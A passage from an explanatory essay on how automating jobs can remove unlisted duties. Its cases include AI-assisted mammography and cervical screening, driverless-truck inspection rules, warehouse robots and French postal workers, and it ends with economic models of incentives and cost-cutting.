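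A study in Michigan gives some idea of what a conversation can add. In 2015, Elliot Dickerson and colleagues set up meetings of about an hour, twice a week, between the on-call surgical team and an abdominal radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Can we talk?*, the surgeon explained the current diagnosis and plan, the group went through the images, and both sides asked questions. Over a year they discussed 100 cases, most of them CT scans. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the discussion led to significant changes in the surgical diagnosis and plan in 43% of cases, and that the meetings seemed to influence decisions even when the original report had contained all the necessary information.

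Matthew Davenport, a member of the team, told AuntMinnie for *Personal touch matters with referring physicians* that a report passes information in one step and cannot take account of anything discovered later. In a conversation, each side can correct the other. But the 43% doesn't measure what Baltimore lost, because a changed plan is not necessarily a better one. The meetings were also more thorough than a quick visit to the reading room, and a specialist's second look at the images might have changed some plans without any discussion.

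Phone calls and typed notes replaced some of the visits. Siegel and colleagues report that radiologists began telephoning doctors much more often about urgent findings, such as a collapsed lung in intensive care. This was possible because they now read images within minutes and were often the first to see the problem. Emergency doctors could type their first impression into the system, and the radiologist would alert them if it was wrong. At many hospitals the reading room is still busy, and *The Radiology Virtual Reading Room* cites a study in which the phone rang as often as every four minutes.

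The new system also made old X-rays easier to find. Wachter describes how hospitals used to lose them. A radiologist who saw a lump in a lung needed an earlier film to check whether it had been there for years, in which case it was probably harmless. When nobody could find one, the patient often had an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors can now usually open the old images with a click, and Wachter thinks few would want to go back to film.

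The Baltimore doctors hardly noticed the change in their habits. CancerNetwork reports a survey of 280 doctors and physician assistants, of whom 40% replied. Of those who replied, 57% said the digital system had not changed how often they consulted radiologists, and only 35% said they consulted them less. Some may have been thinking of phone calls as well as visits, and most also worked at a nearby hospital that still used film. But a manager relying on the survey would have concluded that consultations had fallen a little, when the count for ordinary X-rays showed a drop of more than four fifths. AuntMinnieEurope's *Referring doctors prefer approachable radiologists* reports a later survey of 183 clinicians in Belfast, which found no difference in satisfaction with the radiology service after a similar change. That could mean that nothing important was lost, or that clinicians had forgotten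 the conversations and so did not miss them.

Once the visits became rare, the remaining ones were harder to make. Wachter took some trainees to his hospital's chest reading room and found about eight radiologists with their backs to the door. When he asked one about a confusing patch on a scan, the radiologist asked whether he had looked at the official report. This was a single visit by somebody who missed the old days, but it fits Tillack's finding that clinicians had come to see such trips as a waste of time and radiologists as interruptions. Baker, who chaired radiology at New Jersey Medical School, proposed that radiologists move their workplaces closer to the doctors they served, which would bring back the chance meetings without a return to film.

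### Reading parts of a slide

Cervical screening offers a more direct test of a narrowed examination, because researchers had staff read the same samples in the old way and the new way. In the usual method, a screener searches the whole slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. In the 2000s, two companies sold systems that scanned the slide first and directed the screener to the places most likely to contain abnormal cells. One system showed 10 small areas, or fields, and the other showed 22. A screener who saw anything suspicious in these fields then searched the entire slide.

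The *MAVARIC* trial (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) used 72,837 samples from women in and around Manchester, England. Staff read about a third of the slides only by the usual method. They read the other 48,271 both by that method and with the automated system, and the more serious result determined the woman's care. Screeners using the usual method did not know whether a slide would also go through the automated system. The researchers then compared how well each method found cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to need treatment.

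The guided method found 8% fewer cases than the full search. In 83 women only the full search detected the disease, while in 31 only the guided method did. The gap surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had tended to favor automation. They concluded that it was too large for them to recommend the guided method, even though the method let screeners read 60% to 80% more slides a day.

When the researchers reviewed slides on which the two methods disagreed, they found that the machine had failed to show screeners the abnormal cells in only about a quarter of the missed abnormalities. In most of the others, the cells were in the fields on display and the screener overlooked them.

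Kitchener and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some of the abnormal cells lay near the edge of a field. A screener who searches a slide by hand moves it so that each view overlaps the last, and cells at the edge of one view appear nearer the middle of the next. The automated system jumped from field to field without this overlap. Several screeners also found the guided work monotonous, which may have made them less alert. Inexperience is a less likely cause, because the disagreements were spread evenly over the trial's three years.

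The overlap is easy to leave out of a description of the work. "Examine the slide for abnormal cells" covers the task, and a designer could reasonably conclude that a screener who looks at the 22 most suspicious places has done most of it. The benefit of seeing the same cells twice came from how people moved the slide.

The automation worked very well at identifying slides that needed no human review. The system that showed 10 fields also marked 22% of slides this way. Discarding those slides unread would have missed 3.1% of the serious cases found in the trial, and less than 1% among routine screening samples. The system was therefore more reliable at ruling out whole slides than at showing staff where to look on the rest. Kitchener and colleagues thought this feature deserved further consideration as a way to save staff time.

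Automated reading also did less harm than one might expect from an 8% loss. The researchers modeled the lifetimes of 10,000 women and predicted 72 cancers and 13 deaths with automated reading, compared with 69 cancers and 12 deaths with manual reading. Automated reading caused slightly fewer false alarms, and when the researchers counted the distress of unnecessary follow-up, it did better overall. Kitchener and colleagues urged great caution about this last result because the values for distress came from studies in other countries.

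A Scottish evaluation of about 110,000 samples reached a more favorable conclusion. It found high-grade abnormalities in 1.38% of slides read manually and 1.45% of those read with the 22-field system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But each slide was read with only one method, and the researchers compared what readers reported without checking those reports against disease found in the women. The Manchester team used both methods on the same slides, so it could identify the individual cases that one method had missed.

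### Letting one radiologist do the work of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed both. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

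Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers. The additional cancers were mainly small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*.

A program could find more cancers in total while missing more of the dangerous ones, because the additional cancers could be small tumors that grow too slowly to ever harm the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

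| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% cut in interval cancers described in news reports could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The trial established that removing the second radiologist from most readings did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

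The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so detecting more harmless tumors would also raise it. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard-reading group, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. The AI group therefore had nearly 80 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Most tumors like the extra ones evidently went undiagnosed for two years in the women who had standard reading. Later screening may show that the AI found these tumors early, which would be a benefit, or that some never needed treatment.

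The AI in MASAI was also used differently from the software in the Manchester trial. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and could search beyond the areas the software had picked out. The Manchester screeners saw the rest of a slide only if one of the selected fields made them suspicious. This difference may help explain why MASAI had better results, although its software was also more than a decade newer, and searching a mammogram is very different from searching a slide covered in cells.

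Counting interval cancers helps reveal cancers that screening missed. When a radiologist overlooks a tumor, the woman receives a normal result, and her record looks the same as a healthy woman's. The mistake appears only months later, when she finds a lump and a doctor diagnoses cancer. If someone links that diagnosis to the earlier mammogram, it counts against the screening program. Suppose the second radiologist had a habit that caught cancers, such as going back to an image that seemed slightly off. Losing that habit would increase the number of interval cancers even if nobody had known it existed.

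Even with about 106,000 women and two years of follow-up, the method could not rule out an 18% increase. It also counts only breast cancers, so it would not reveal the loss of anything else a second radiologist might have noticed on a mammogram.

Researchers could count missed disease after eye and skin screening in the same way, but they would have to count more than what the software checks for. This would include later glaucoma diagnoses in people with a negative IDx-DR result, and skin cancer anywhere on the body in people whom DERM discharges. A study that followed only the photographed mole would record the software as correct even if the patient had a melanoma elsewhere.

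## What drivers and warehouse workers did besides moving goods

People who move goods usually also look after the vehicle and its load, learn things about a district that no map shows, and deal with whoever they meet on the way. A description such as "move goods from A to B" leaves these tasks out, so a truck that drives itself safely to the right address meets it in full. Some of truck drivers' other duties were already written into American law before anyone built a driverless truck, so trucking shows what happens to duties that are written down. Few comparable rules cover delivery drivers' routes, warehouse workers' walking or mail carriers' conversations.

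### Looking after the truck and its load

Gittleman and Monaco argue in *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020) that press predictions of automation soon eliminating millions of truck-driving jobs were overstated, partly because drivers do more than drive. Their 2019 article, *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, mentions checking vehicles, securing cargo, keeping logs and serving customers, and describes many of drivers' tasks as nowhere close to automatable. Brookings' *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor* adds fixing equipment and making deliveries.

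Gittleman and Monaco expect long-haul trucking, which accounts for a minority of trucking jobs, to be much easier to automate than local delivery. Long-haul drivers meet fewer customers but are alone with the load for hours. A task that is hard to automate protects a driver's job only as long as the company needs somebody in the cab to do it. Driverless trucking companies are giving such tasks to workers at depots and stops along the route.

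Drivers check their cargo during the trip, because a strap that was tight at the depot can work loose as the load settles. Section 392.9 of the federal safety regulations requires a driver to examine the load and whatever holds it in place within the first 50 miles, then again at each change of duty status, or after three hours or 150 miles, whichever comes first. On a 600-mile run at 60 miles an hour, that means stopping at about 50, 200, 350 and 500 miles. The rule exempts sealed loads that the driver has orders not to open, and loads packed in a way that makes inspection impracticable.

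The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), which sets inspection standards for trucks in North America, approved a different arrangement for driverless trucks in September 2022. As CVSA describes it, a trip works like this:

1. Trained employees of the trucking company inspect the truck before it leaves. They have taken a 40-hour course and passed an exam.
2. If they find a defect, the company must repair it before the truck can go.
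3. On the road, the truck signals to the police that it has passed inspection, that its automated driving system works, and that it is operating in the conditions it was designed for.
4. The truck passes weigh stations and other fixed inspection sites without stopping. Police inspect it at the roadside only if they see an imminent hazard or are investigating a crash.
5. Company staff inspect it again at set intervals during the trip.

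The standard is 45 pages long and has a pass mark of 90%, according to slides from the Transportation Research Board's *Enabling Automated Truck Inspection for Safety* (2022). One precedent was the inspection of trucks carrying radioactive material, which must have no defects when they set off. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the pre-trip inspection takes 30 to 40 minutes. A driver who wants to get moving may well spend less time than that, so this duty could be done better without a driver.

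The CVSA inspection program for driverless trucks weakens an independent check. Police officers can now stop a truck at a weigh station and inspect it with the driver's help, but under the program they will mostly rely on an inspection by the company's own staff. There will also be nobody in the cab to hear a loose tarpaulin flapping or feel the load shift on a bend. Sensors could detect some of these problems if designers think to fit them, but the rest will go unnoticed until the next scheduled stop.

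The inspection has also created a new job. Daniel Goff of Kodiak, a driverless truck company, told Heavy Duty Trucking that the inspectors would work at private fleets, truck stops and ports, and that the job would suit people who know trucks but no longer want to drive long distances. Kodiak benefits from describing the change this way, and it chairs the industry task force that helped CVSA work out the details.

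Parts of the system were still unfinished in late 2026. CVSA said at the outset that its program waived no existing rules until trucks could transmit their inspection results to the police. Heavy Duty Trucking's *PrePass, Kodiak Connect Driverless Trucks to Roadside Enforcement* (2026) reported in September on a system that will let enforcement agencies verify the results for Kodiak's trucks and decide whether the trucks can skip a screening site. Federal regulations are still written for trucks with human drivers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, had planned to propose new inspection and maintenance rules in August, but *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that they had not appeared when the Department of Transportation published its automated vehicle strategy on September 3.

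The companies are going ahead without waiting for those rules. Kodiak said in September that it was on track to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year and that its safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough, was 93% complete (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). In August, California gave Kodiak and its competitor Aurora the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules behind the permits repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026).

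### Triangles on the road, beacons on the cab

When a truck breaks down on a highway, the driver has to get out and warn the traffic behind. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) requires the driver to turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, place warning devices at specified distances in front of and behind the truck. The devices are three reflective triangles or at least six fusees, a type of road flare. If the truck has stopped within 500 feet of a curve or hilltop, the driver must place them where approaching traffic can see them in time.

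A driverless truck has nobody to set out warning triangles on the road. In 2023 the driverless-vehicle companies Aurora and Waymo asked FMCSA to let such trucks use flashing lights on the cab instead. The agency refused in a notice published in December 2024. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reported that the companies had not supplied enough data, but that Aurora could file an updated request.

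Aurora sued. In October 2025 FMCSA granted a three-month waiver, and the company said it would drop the case, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. FMCSA issued more waivers, the last of which ran until October 9, 2026. By then it had granted a full exemption, effective from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. Any company with equivalent trucks can use it after notifying the agency in writing and showing that it meets the conditions. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, gives the terms:

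- The beacons must flash amber to the front and rear, meet a brightness standard and have backup power.
- They must come on as soon as possible and within five minutes, half the time a driver gets to set out triangles.
- The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials under the exemption.
- Companies must report to FMCSA every year, and within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been.

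Beacons have advantages over warning triangles. Nobody has to walk along a highway in traffic to place them, and they can start flashing before a driver could find the triangles. Aurora also points out that wind can blow a triangle away or knock it over. The company suggested that FMCSA consider allowing beacons on trucks with human drivers too.

A beacon's main disadvantage is that it stays on the truck. On a bend, a driver can walk back and put a triangle where approaching drivers will see it before they see the truck. Groups that objected to the exemption raised this problem for curves and hills, and warned that the trailer might block the lights. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their trucks, argued that Aurora's evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. CDLLife quotes a comment from the owner of three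 dump trucks, who noted that triangles "don't require power" and stay visible after a total electrical failure. The requirement for backup power partly answers this objection.

Road use provided little evidence for or against the beacons. In the first three months of the waiver, Aurora used them on 34 trucks that drove more than 500,000 miles, and none was in a collision while stopped with the beacons on. But the beacons were on for less than 10 hours in total, or about 18 minutes per truck. Even if such stops led to a crash every four hours on average, an appalling rate, there would be about one chance in 12 of seeing none in 10 hours. The case for beacons therefore depended much more on two studies from 2022. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute carried out one, with Waymo's sponsorship, and Aurora wrote the other. FMCSA concluded from the studies and test data that beacons used under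 its new conditions would be at least as safe as triangles.

Cargo checks and roadside warnings survived the redesign in some form because the law had listed them. Aurora had to apply to a regulator before it could stop setting out warning triangles, and the regulator had to publish the request, hear objections and give reasons for its decision, which may turn out to be right or wrong. A company needs no exemption to stop doing things that were never required, such as pulling over to see whether the people in a crashed car are hurt, or phoning a customer to say that rain has got into the trailer.

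Some duties are only partly listed. Drivers who haul hazardous materials must carry shipping papers, but a driver who survives a crash can also tell firefighters what is leaking and how to switch off the engine. Lockridge reports that federal agencies are working on how emergency crews would get information about the cargo, contact a remote operator and disable the driving system when nobody is aboard. Regulators took up this duty before driverless trucks became common.

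A legal list can also preserve a duty that is no longer useful. The federal rule on warning devices included liquid-burning flares until February 2026, and removing them required a formal change to the regulations.

### Why drivers leave the shortest route

A delivery driver's computer has to find the shortest route through the day's stops, given the travel times between them. Mathematicians call this the traveling salesman problem. Modern programs solve it extremely well for the number of stops one van makes, but experienced drivers often take a different route from the one the computer suggests.

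Drivers may know that the only legal parking space serves three buildings, so it is quicker to deliver to all three on foot than to drive to each. A school street may be impassable at three in the afternoon. A shop may take deliveries only before it opens, or a parcel may be buried behind others until the van is half empty. None of this appears in a table of travel times, so a route that looks ten minutes longer on the computer can get the driver home earlier.

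In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, to see whether algorithms could learn such habits. The organizers released data on 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers drove in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Competitors developed their programs on about two thirds of the routes. The organizers tested the programs on the rest, providing the stops but not the order in which the driver had visited them.

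The organizers scored entries by how closely they matched what the drivers had done, not by the length of the route, so an algorithm that found a much shorter route than the driver's would have scored badly. An entry that put every stop in the driver's order scored zero, the best possible score. The score rose as more stops fell out of order, and it rose further if the misplaced stops were a long drive apart, so swapping two houses on the same street raised it much less than crossing the city twice.

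William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun won the $100,000 first prize and described their method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. Amazon's data assigned stops to small zones. The team found regularities in how drivers moved between zones, such as finishing one before starting the next and visiting related zones together. They turned these regularities into constraints and penalized routes for each one they broke. Their program started with a complete route and kept making small changes to it, looking for a short route with few penalties.

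Suppose one route takes 100 minutes but leaves a zone and comes back to it later, while another takes 104 minutes and finishes each zone in turn. An ordinary program would choose the first. The winning program would generally choose the second, even without any information about parking or school traffic. Drivers can't fully put into words what they know about a district, but the order of their stops reflects some of it. AI developers rely on a similar effect when they train models on records of human work.

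It is less clear whose knowledge the program recovered. Cook, Held and Helsgaun point out that a route can depend on warehouse sorting and van loading as well as on the driver's preferences. If staff pack the parcels for each zone together, a driver has reason to finish one zone before starting the next, even without knowing the neighborhood. Some of the habits in the data may therefore have come from Amazon's planning.

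A program that learns to match the drivers also copies their mistakes. Amazon graded the routes it released for training by quality, which helped competitors avoid learning from the worst. But a route graded as good can still include a detour that made sense only during roadworks in 2018. If a company later required its drivers to follow the program's routes, they would have fewer chances to find better ones, and the next set of data would reflect less of the drivers' own judgment and more of the program's output.

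### Packers who chose another box

At a warehouse run by the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm told packing workers which box to use for an order and how to arrange the items to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Helpful departures are easier to tell from mistakes here because the researchers could measure how long each one took. On the whole, the departures made packing slower.

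The researchers identified two reasons why workers departed from the instructions. Sometimes the worker had information that the algorithm lacked. For example, a coat that the system treated as a solid block might fold to fit a smaller box. Other times the instructions were too complicated to follow easily. A set of items might fit the chosen box only if the worker turned each one the right way and packed them in the right order. Workers who struggled with this would give up and fetch a bigger box.

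Sun, Zhang and colleagues responded to the second kind of departure by changing the algorithm, though managers could have trained or penalized workers instead. They used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. The company then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one.

| Packages for which the researchers predicted a switch | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
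|---|---|---|
| Workers switched to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | – | 4.5% shorter |

The gain is modest and applies only to the targeted packages, but the random assignment makes it convincing. Workers still rejected the new instructions for nearly a quarter of these packages. The roomier boxes also use more cardboard and truck space, which the old algorithm was designed to limit. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of packers' time, boxes and transport.

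A worker who folds a coat into a smaller box saves material and corrects the algorithm's choice. A worker who gives up on a tight box is harder to judge. If a more patient colleague could have packed it in the same time, switching to a larger box was wasteful. If the arrangement would have taken anyone an extra minute, the instructions were poor and the worker was right to ignore them. Departing from the instructions is most likely to help when the worker can see something missing from the data, or when the algorithm is designed for a narrower goal than the company's. It is most likely to be a mistake when the worker is tired, in a hurry or following an old habit.

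The same distinction applies to delivery routes but is harder to draw there. A packer's choice takes seconds and affects one box. A driver's detour might save time at the next stop, spare a customer a walk, or take the driver past a favorite café, and the van's location record looks much the same in each case. The organizers of the routing challenge measured success by closeness to the driver's route, while Alibaba's managers could check whether workers' deviations saved time. But a company that judges deviations only by time will count a driver as slow for walking a parcel up to a disabled customer's door.

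### Walking in the warehouse

In a conventional warehouse, a picker walks the aisles, takes items from the shelves and carries or wheels them to the packing area. In many of Amazon's warehouses, low robots instead slide under the shelves and bring them to a picker who stays at a workstation. If the task is described only as picking items, this change looks like pure gain, because the picker no longer spends time walking.

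In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robots were associated with about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones.

Both results make sense. A picker at a workstation has fewer chances to trip, collide with a cart or strain under a heavy load far from help. But the picker now reaches, grips and turns for almost the whole shift, and managers can raise the hourly target because the next shelf is always ready. Walking to the next aisle used to rest the picker's arms and change their posture. It also added variety to the day, which may have helped people stay alert.

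By the study's percentages, the total number of injuries rises unless severe injuries had outnumbered minor ones by nearly two to one. But the total is a poor guide to the harm, because a worker would reasonably accept several sore wrists to avoid one crushed foot, unless a sore wrist becomes a permanent injury. A company that looked only at severe injuries would see a clear success, even though counting every injury equally might show a failure.

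Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, and those warehouses may differ from the others in age, layout, products or management. A site could also record more minor injuries because its staff report them more carefully. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the mix of injuries changes with robots than that the loss of walking causes the change. A higher work rate alone might explain much of the increase.

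Walking disappeared in much the same way as the unlisted duties, although nobody else relied on the picker to do it. The description of the work recorded how long walking took but left out what it did for the worker's body. Managers could correct this without giving up the robots by rotating people between picking and other jobs, scheduling short breaks or lowering the hourly target. Each of these changes would use up some of the time that the robots had saved.

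### The mail carrier's visits

Mail carriers in France used to stop and talk to older people on their rounds, and some would notice if a regular customer did not come to the door. These visits were free and not part of the carriers' official work, but the French post office, La Poste, now sells them.

The sociologist Nicolas Jounin took a job as a mail carrier at La Poste to study how the company organizes the work, and wrote about it in *Le caché de La Poste* (2021). La Poste calculates how long a round should take by counting how often a carrier performs each action, multiplying each count by a standard time for that action and adding up the results. With invented figures, 600 letterboxes at 10 seconds each, 20 registered letters at 90 seconds each and 90 minutes of travel add up to three hours and 40 minutes.

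Talking to a customer has no standard time, so it adds nothing to the calculated time for a round. A carrier who spends two minutes with each of ten people must work faster to make up the 20 minutes, finish late or stop talking. When people send fewer letters, the calculated time falls, and La Poste can add streets to the round. The workload stays the same on paper, but the carrier loses any slack they had used for conversation, so the visits can end without La Poste banning them.

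Without standard times, one carrier might have a round twice as hard as a colleague's, and managers would have to settle complaints by guesswork. A carrier could also use generous timings to go home early, which wouldn't benefit anyone on the round. But standard times become a problem when the company treats their total as a full account of what the carrier does.

In 2017 La Poste turned mail carriers' visits to elderly people into a paid, scheduled service called *Veiller sur mes parents* ("watch over my parents"). The family pays a monthly subscription, a carrier visits their relative on agreed days, and the family hears how the visit went.

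Subscribers may well be better off with paid visits than they were before. Not every carrier stopped to talk, and one who did might be away sick or move to another round. A paid visit is scheduled for an agreed day, and someone is responsible if it doesn't happen. A daughter in another city also learns that her father seemed unwell, which she might never have heard from a carrier who had no way to reach her.

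Mail carriers' old, unpaid visits did not depend on having a family that could pay. They also reached people who would never have asked for help and whose relatives did not know they needed it. There is no count of these visits or of how often a carrier found someone who had fallen, so nobody can say how much they were worth. A carrier still delivers letters to a widower without a subscription and can knock if yesterday's are still in the box, but the time calculated for the round does not include waiting for an answer.

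## Why unmeasured duties are cut and why the loss goes unnoticed

La Poste's timings could end carriers' conversations with customers without anyone forbidding them. Two economic models from the 1990s explain how a manager can lose a valuable duty this way while acting sensibly on the available figures. The first is about how employers reward people, and the second is about who keeps the money when someone cuts costs.

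### Bonuses for the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students test answers to improve her own rating.

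The model needs only a few symbols:

- t₁ is the worker's effort on the measured task (basic skills), and t₂ is effort on the unmeasured task (creative thinking).
- C(t₁ + t₂) is what the work costs the worker in tiredness and lost time. It depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.
- x = t₁ + ε is the test result the employer sees, where ε is random error.
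- αx + β is the worker's pay. β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus for each unit of measured performance.

An extra hour on the measured task earns α on average, while an equally tiring hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing. If α is above zero, a worker who cares only about pay and effort will therefore move all their time to the measured task, leaving t₂, the time spent on the unmeasured task, at zero. The worker is willing to do both only if an extra hour pays the same on each, which here requires α to be zero.

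In this model, people on a fixed wage still put in a certain amount of effort because they take some pleasure in their jobs. They don't mind how they divide that effort between tasks, so the employer can ask for some of each. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage beats any bonus.

Suppose a teacher will work eight hours a day without a bonus, spending t₁ hours on basic skills, which are tested, and t₂ hours on untested work. The value of the day is 100 × √(t₁ × t₂). Four hours on each produces a value of 400, and a split of seven hours and one produces about 265. A bonus for test scores might persuade the teacher to work ten hours, but all ten would go on basic skills, and the value would be zero. A more accurate test would not help, because the bonus would still draw effort away from everything outside the test.

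The result rests on two strong assumptions, that the job is worthless without the unmeasured duty and that the two tasks compete for effort. Few jobs meet the first, and if the duty adds only a little, the extra effort from a bonus may be worth more than what is lost. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus is proportional to B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the strain of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. The best bonus is smaller when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and larger when doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). The second case may apply to the accounting clerk in Suchman's study, because routine matching made the files familiar enough to search.

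Holmstrom and Milgrom point to patterns that fit the theory. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where an individual's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. These patterns could have other causes, but the theory explains why so many employers pay fixed wages for work they could partly measure.

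The model applies mainly to the people who introduce the software, since software does not get tired or work for a bonus. A manager reviewed on cost per case has good reason to lower that cost and little reason to ask what else the staff were doing. Software built only for the measured task does none of the unmeasured work (t₂ = 0), and no change in pay can alter that.

The theory can also be used to argue for automation. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the most easily measured tasks, with stronger incentives, and give the other the rest. By analogy, a machine could do the measurable work while a person on a fixed wage does the rest. This works only if the tasks can be separated and the employer keeps the person.

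### Who keeps the savings

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service, such as a prison, and when it should hire a company to run it. A contract can specify the basic service and its price, but nobody can foresee every situation that might affect quality. The company might therefore be able to run the prison with fewer or cheaper guards without breaking the contract.

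Suppose the prison's manager puts effort e into finding savings, which lowers costs by c(e) and quality by b(e), both expressed in money. Society gains c(e) − b(e) − e. A contractor who keeps the savings gains c(e) − e, because the loss of quality falls on prisoners, guards and the public. Society does best if the effort stops where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, the point where one more unit of effort brings one unit of benefit after subtracting the harm to quality. The contractor continues until c′(e) = 1 and so cuts too much.

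Suppose a new night rota saves the contractor 10,000, takes 3,000 worth of the manager's time to arrange, and makes the prison less safe by an amount worth 8,000. The contractor is 7,000 better off, but society as a whole is 1,000 worse off.

A government employee needs official approval for such a change and receives only part of the benefit, so has less incentive to find savings, whether harmful or harmless, or to improve the service. Hart and colleagues therefore expect private provision to be cheaper in general, with quality that may be better or worse. A review by Alexander Volokh, with figures up to the end of 2000, found the comparative studies cautiously favorable to private prisons. Contractors are tempted to cut quality where the contract has a gap, but they do not always do so.

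A department that automates its own work is in the contractor's position if it keeps the savings and someone else bears the loss. An unlisted duty is also harder to protect than quality is in Hart and colleagues' model. They assume that the government can see quality fall but cannot prove it in court. The government can still refuse a cost cut in a prison it owns. A senior manager who has never heard of an unlisted duty has no reason to refuse a cut that removes it, even with the authority to do so.

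### When a saving of 40 is a loss of 20

In an invented example, a person handles a case for 100 and a machine does it for 60, so the employer reports a saving of 40 per case. But the person also had an unlisted duty that mattered in one case in 200 and was then worth 12,000. Averaged over all cases, that duty was worth 60 per case (12,000 ÷ 200). If it ends with the role, the employer loses 20 per case instead of saving 40.

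Over 1,000 cases, the accounts show 40,000 saved. About five of those cases needed the duty, and omitting it lost 60,000 in total. The other 995 were cheaper without it, and a manager could look through hundreds of them without finding anything wrong.

Hart and colleagues assume in their model that the saving is always at least as large as the harm to quality. They accept that the harm could be larger in practice, for instance if a contractor failed to train its guards.

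Automation is worthwhile whenever p × V is less than the saving, where p is how often the duty matters and V is its value when it does. Small changes to these numbers can reverse the conclusion.

| Situation | Reported saving per case | Value lost per case | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty matters once in 200 cases and is worth 12,000 | 40 | 60 | Loss of 20 |
| It matters once in 300 cases | 40 | 40 | Break-even |
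| It matters once in 400 cases | 40 | 30 | Gain of 10 |
| It matters once in 200 cases but is worth 4,000 | 40 | 20 | Gain of 20 |
| It is worth 12,000, but the person did it only half the time | 40 | 30 | Gain of 10 |
| The machine costs 30 instead of 60 | 70 | 60 | Gain of 10 |

People defending a role can easily forget the fifth row. Tired or distracted workers miss things, so the fair comparison is with what the person usually did, which may be well short of what a good colleague would have done on a good day. A machine may also make fewer mistakes on the listed task, and that benefit should be counted.

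In practice, nobody knows p or V exactly. If the duty might matter anywhere from once in 100 cases to once in 1,000, the result could be anything from a loss of 80 to a gain of 28. An employer who leaves the duty out is also guessing, because doing so in effect sets its value at zero.

The value of an unlisted duty can even be negative, because some of these duties should be cut. A clerk may move friends up a waiting list, which the friends rely on and no job description mentions. If this happens once in 200 cases and does 2,000 of harm to the people who wait longer, the average harm is 10 per case, and automation is worth 50 instead of 40. Discretion is worth less when people use it for their own ends. Shleifer, writing separately about government ownership, argued that political patronage and corruption strengthen the case for private provision. Gatekeeping can also be arbitrary without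 anyone intending it, as when a patient's chance of urgent care in England depended on which clinician took the call.

The same discretion can produce both good and bad exceptions. A clerk may accept a late housing application because the applicant was in hospital, or because the applicant is the clerk's cousin. In both cases, the records may show only that the clerk accepted a late application. A system that rejects every late application ends both the kindness and the favoritism, and the employer may not learn that it has ended either.

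### Four reasons for silence

An employer might expect to discover a loss of 20 per case eventually. Four features of unlisted duties make that less likely.

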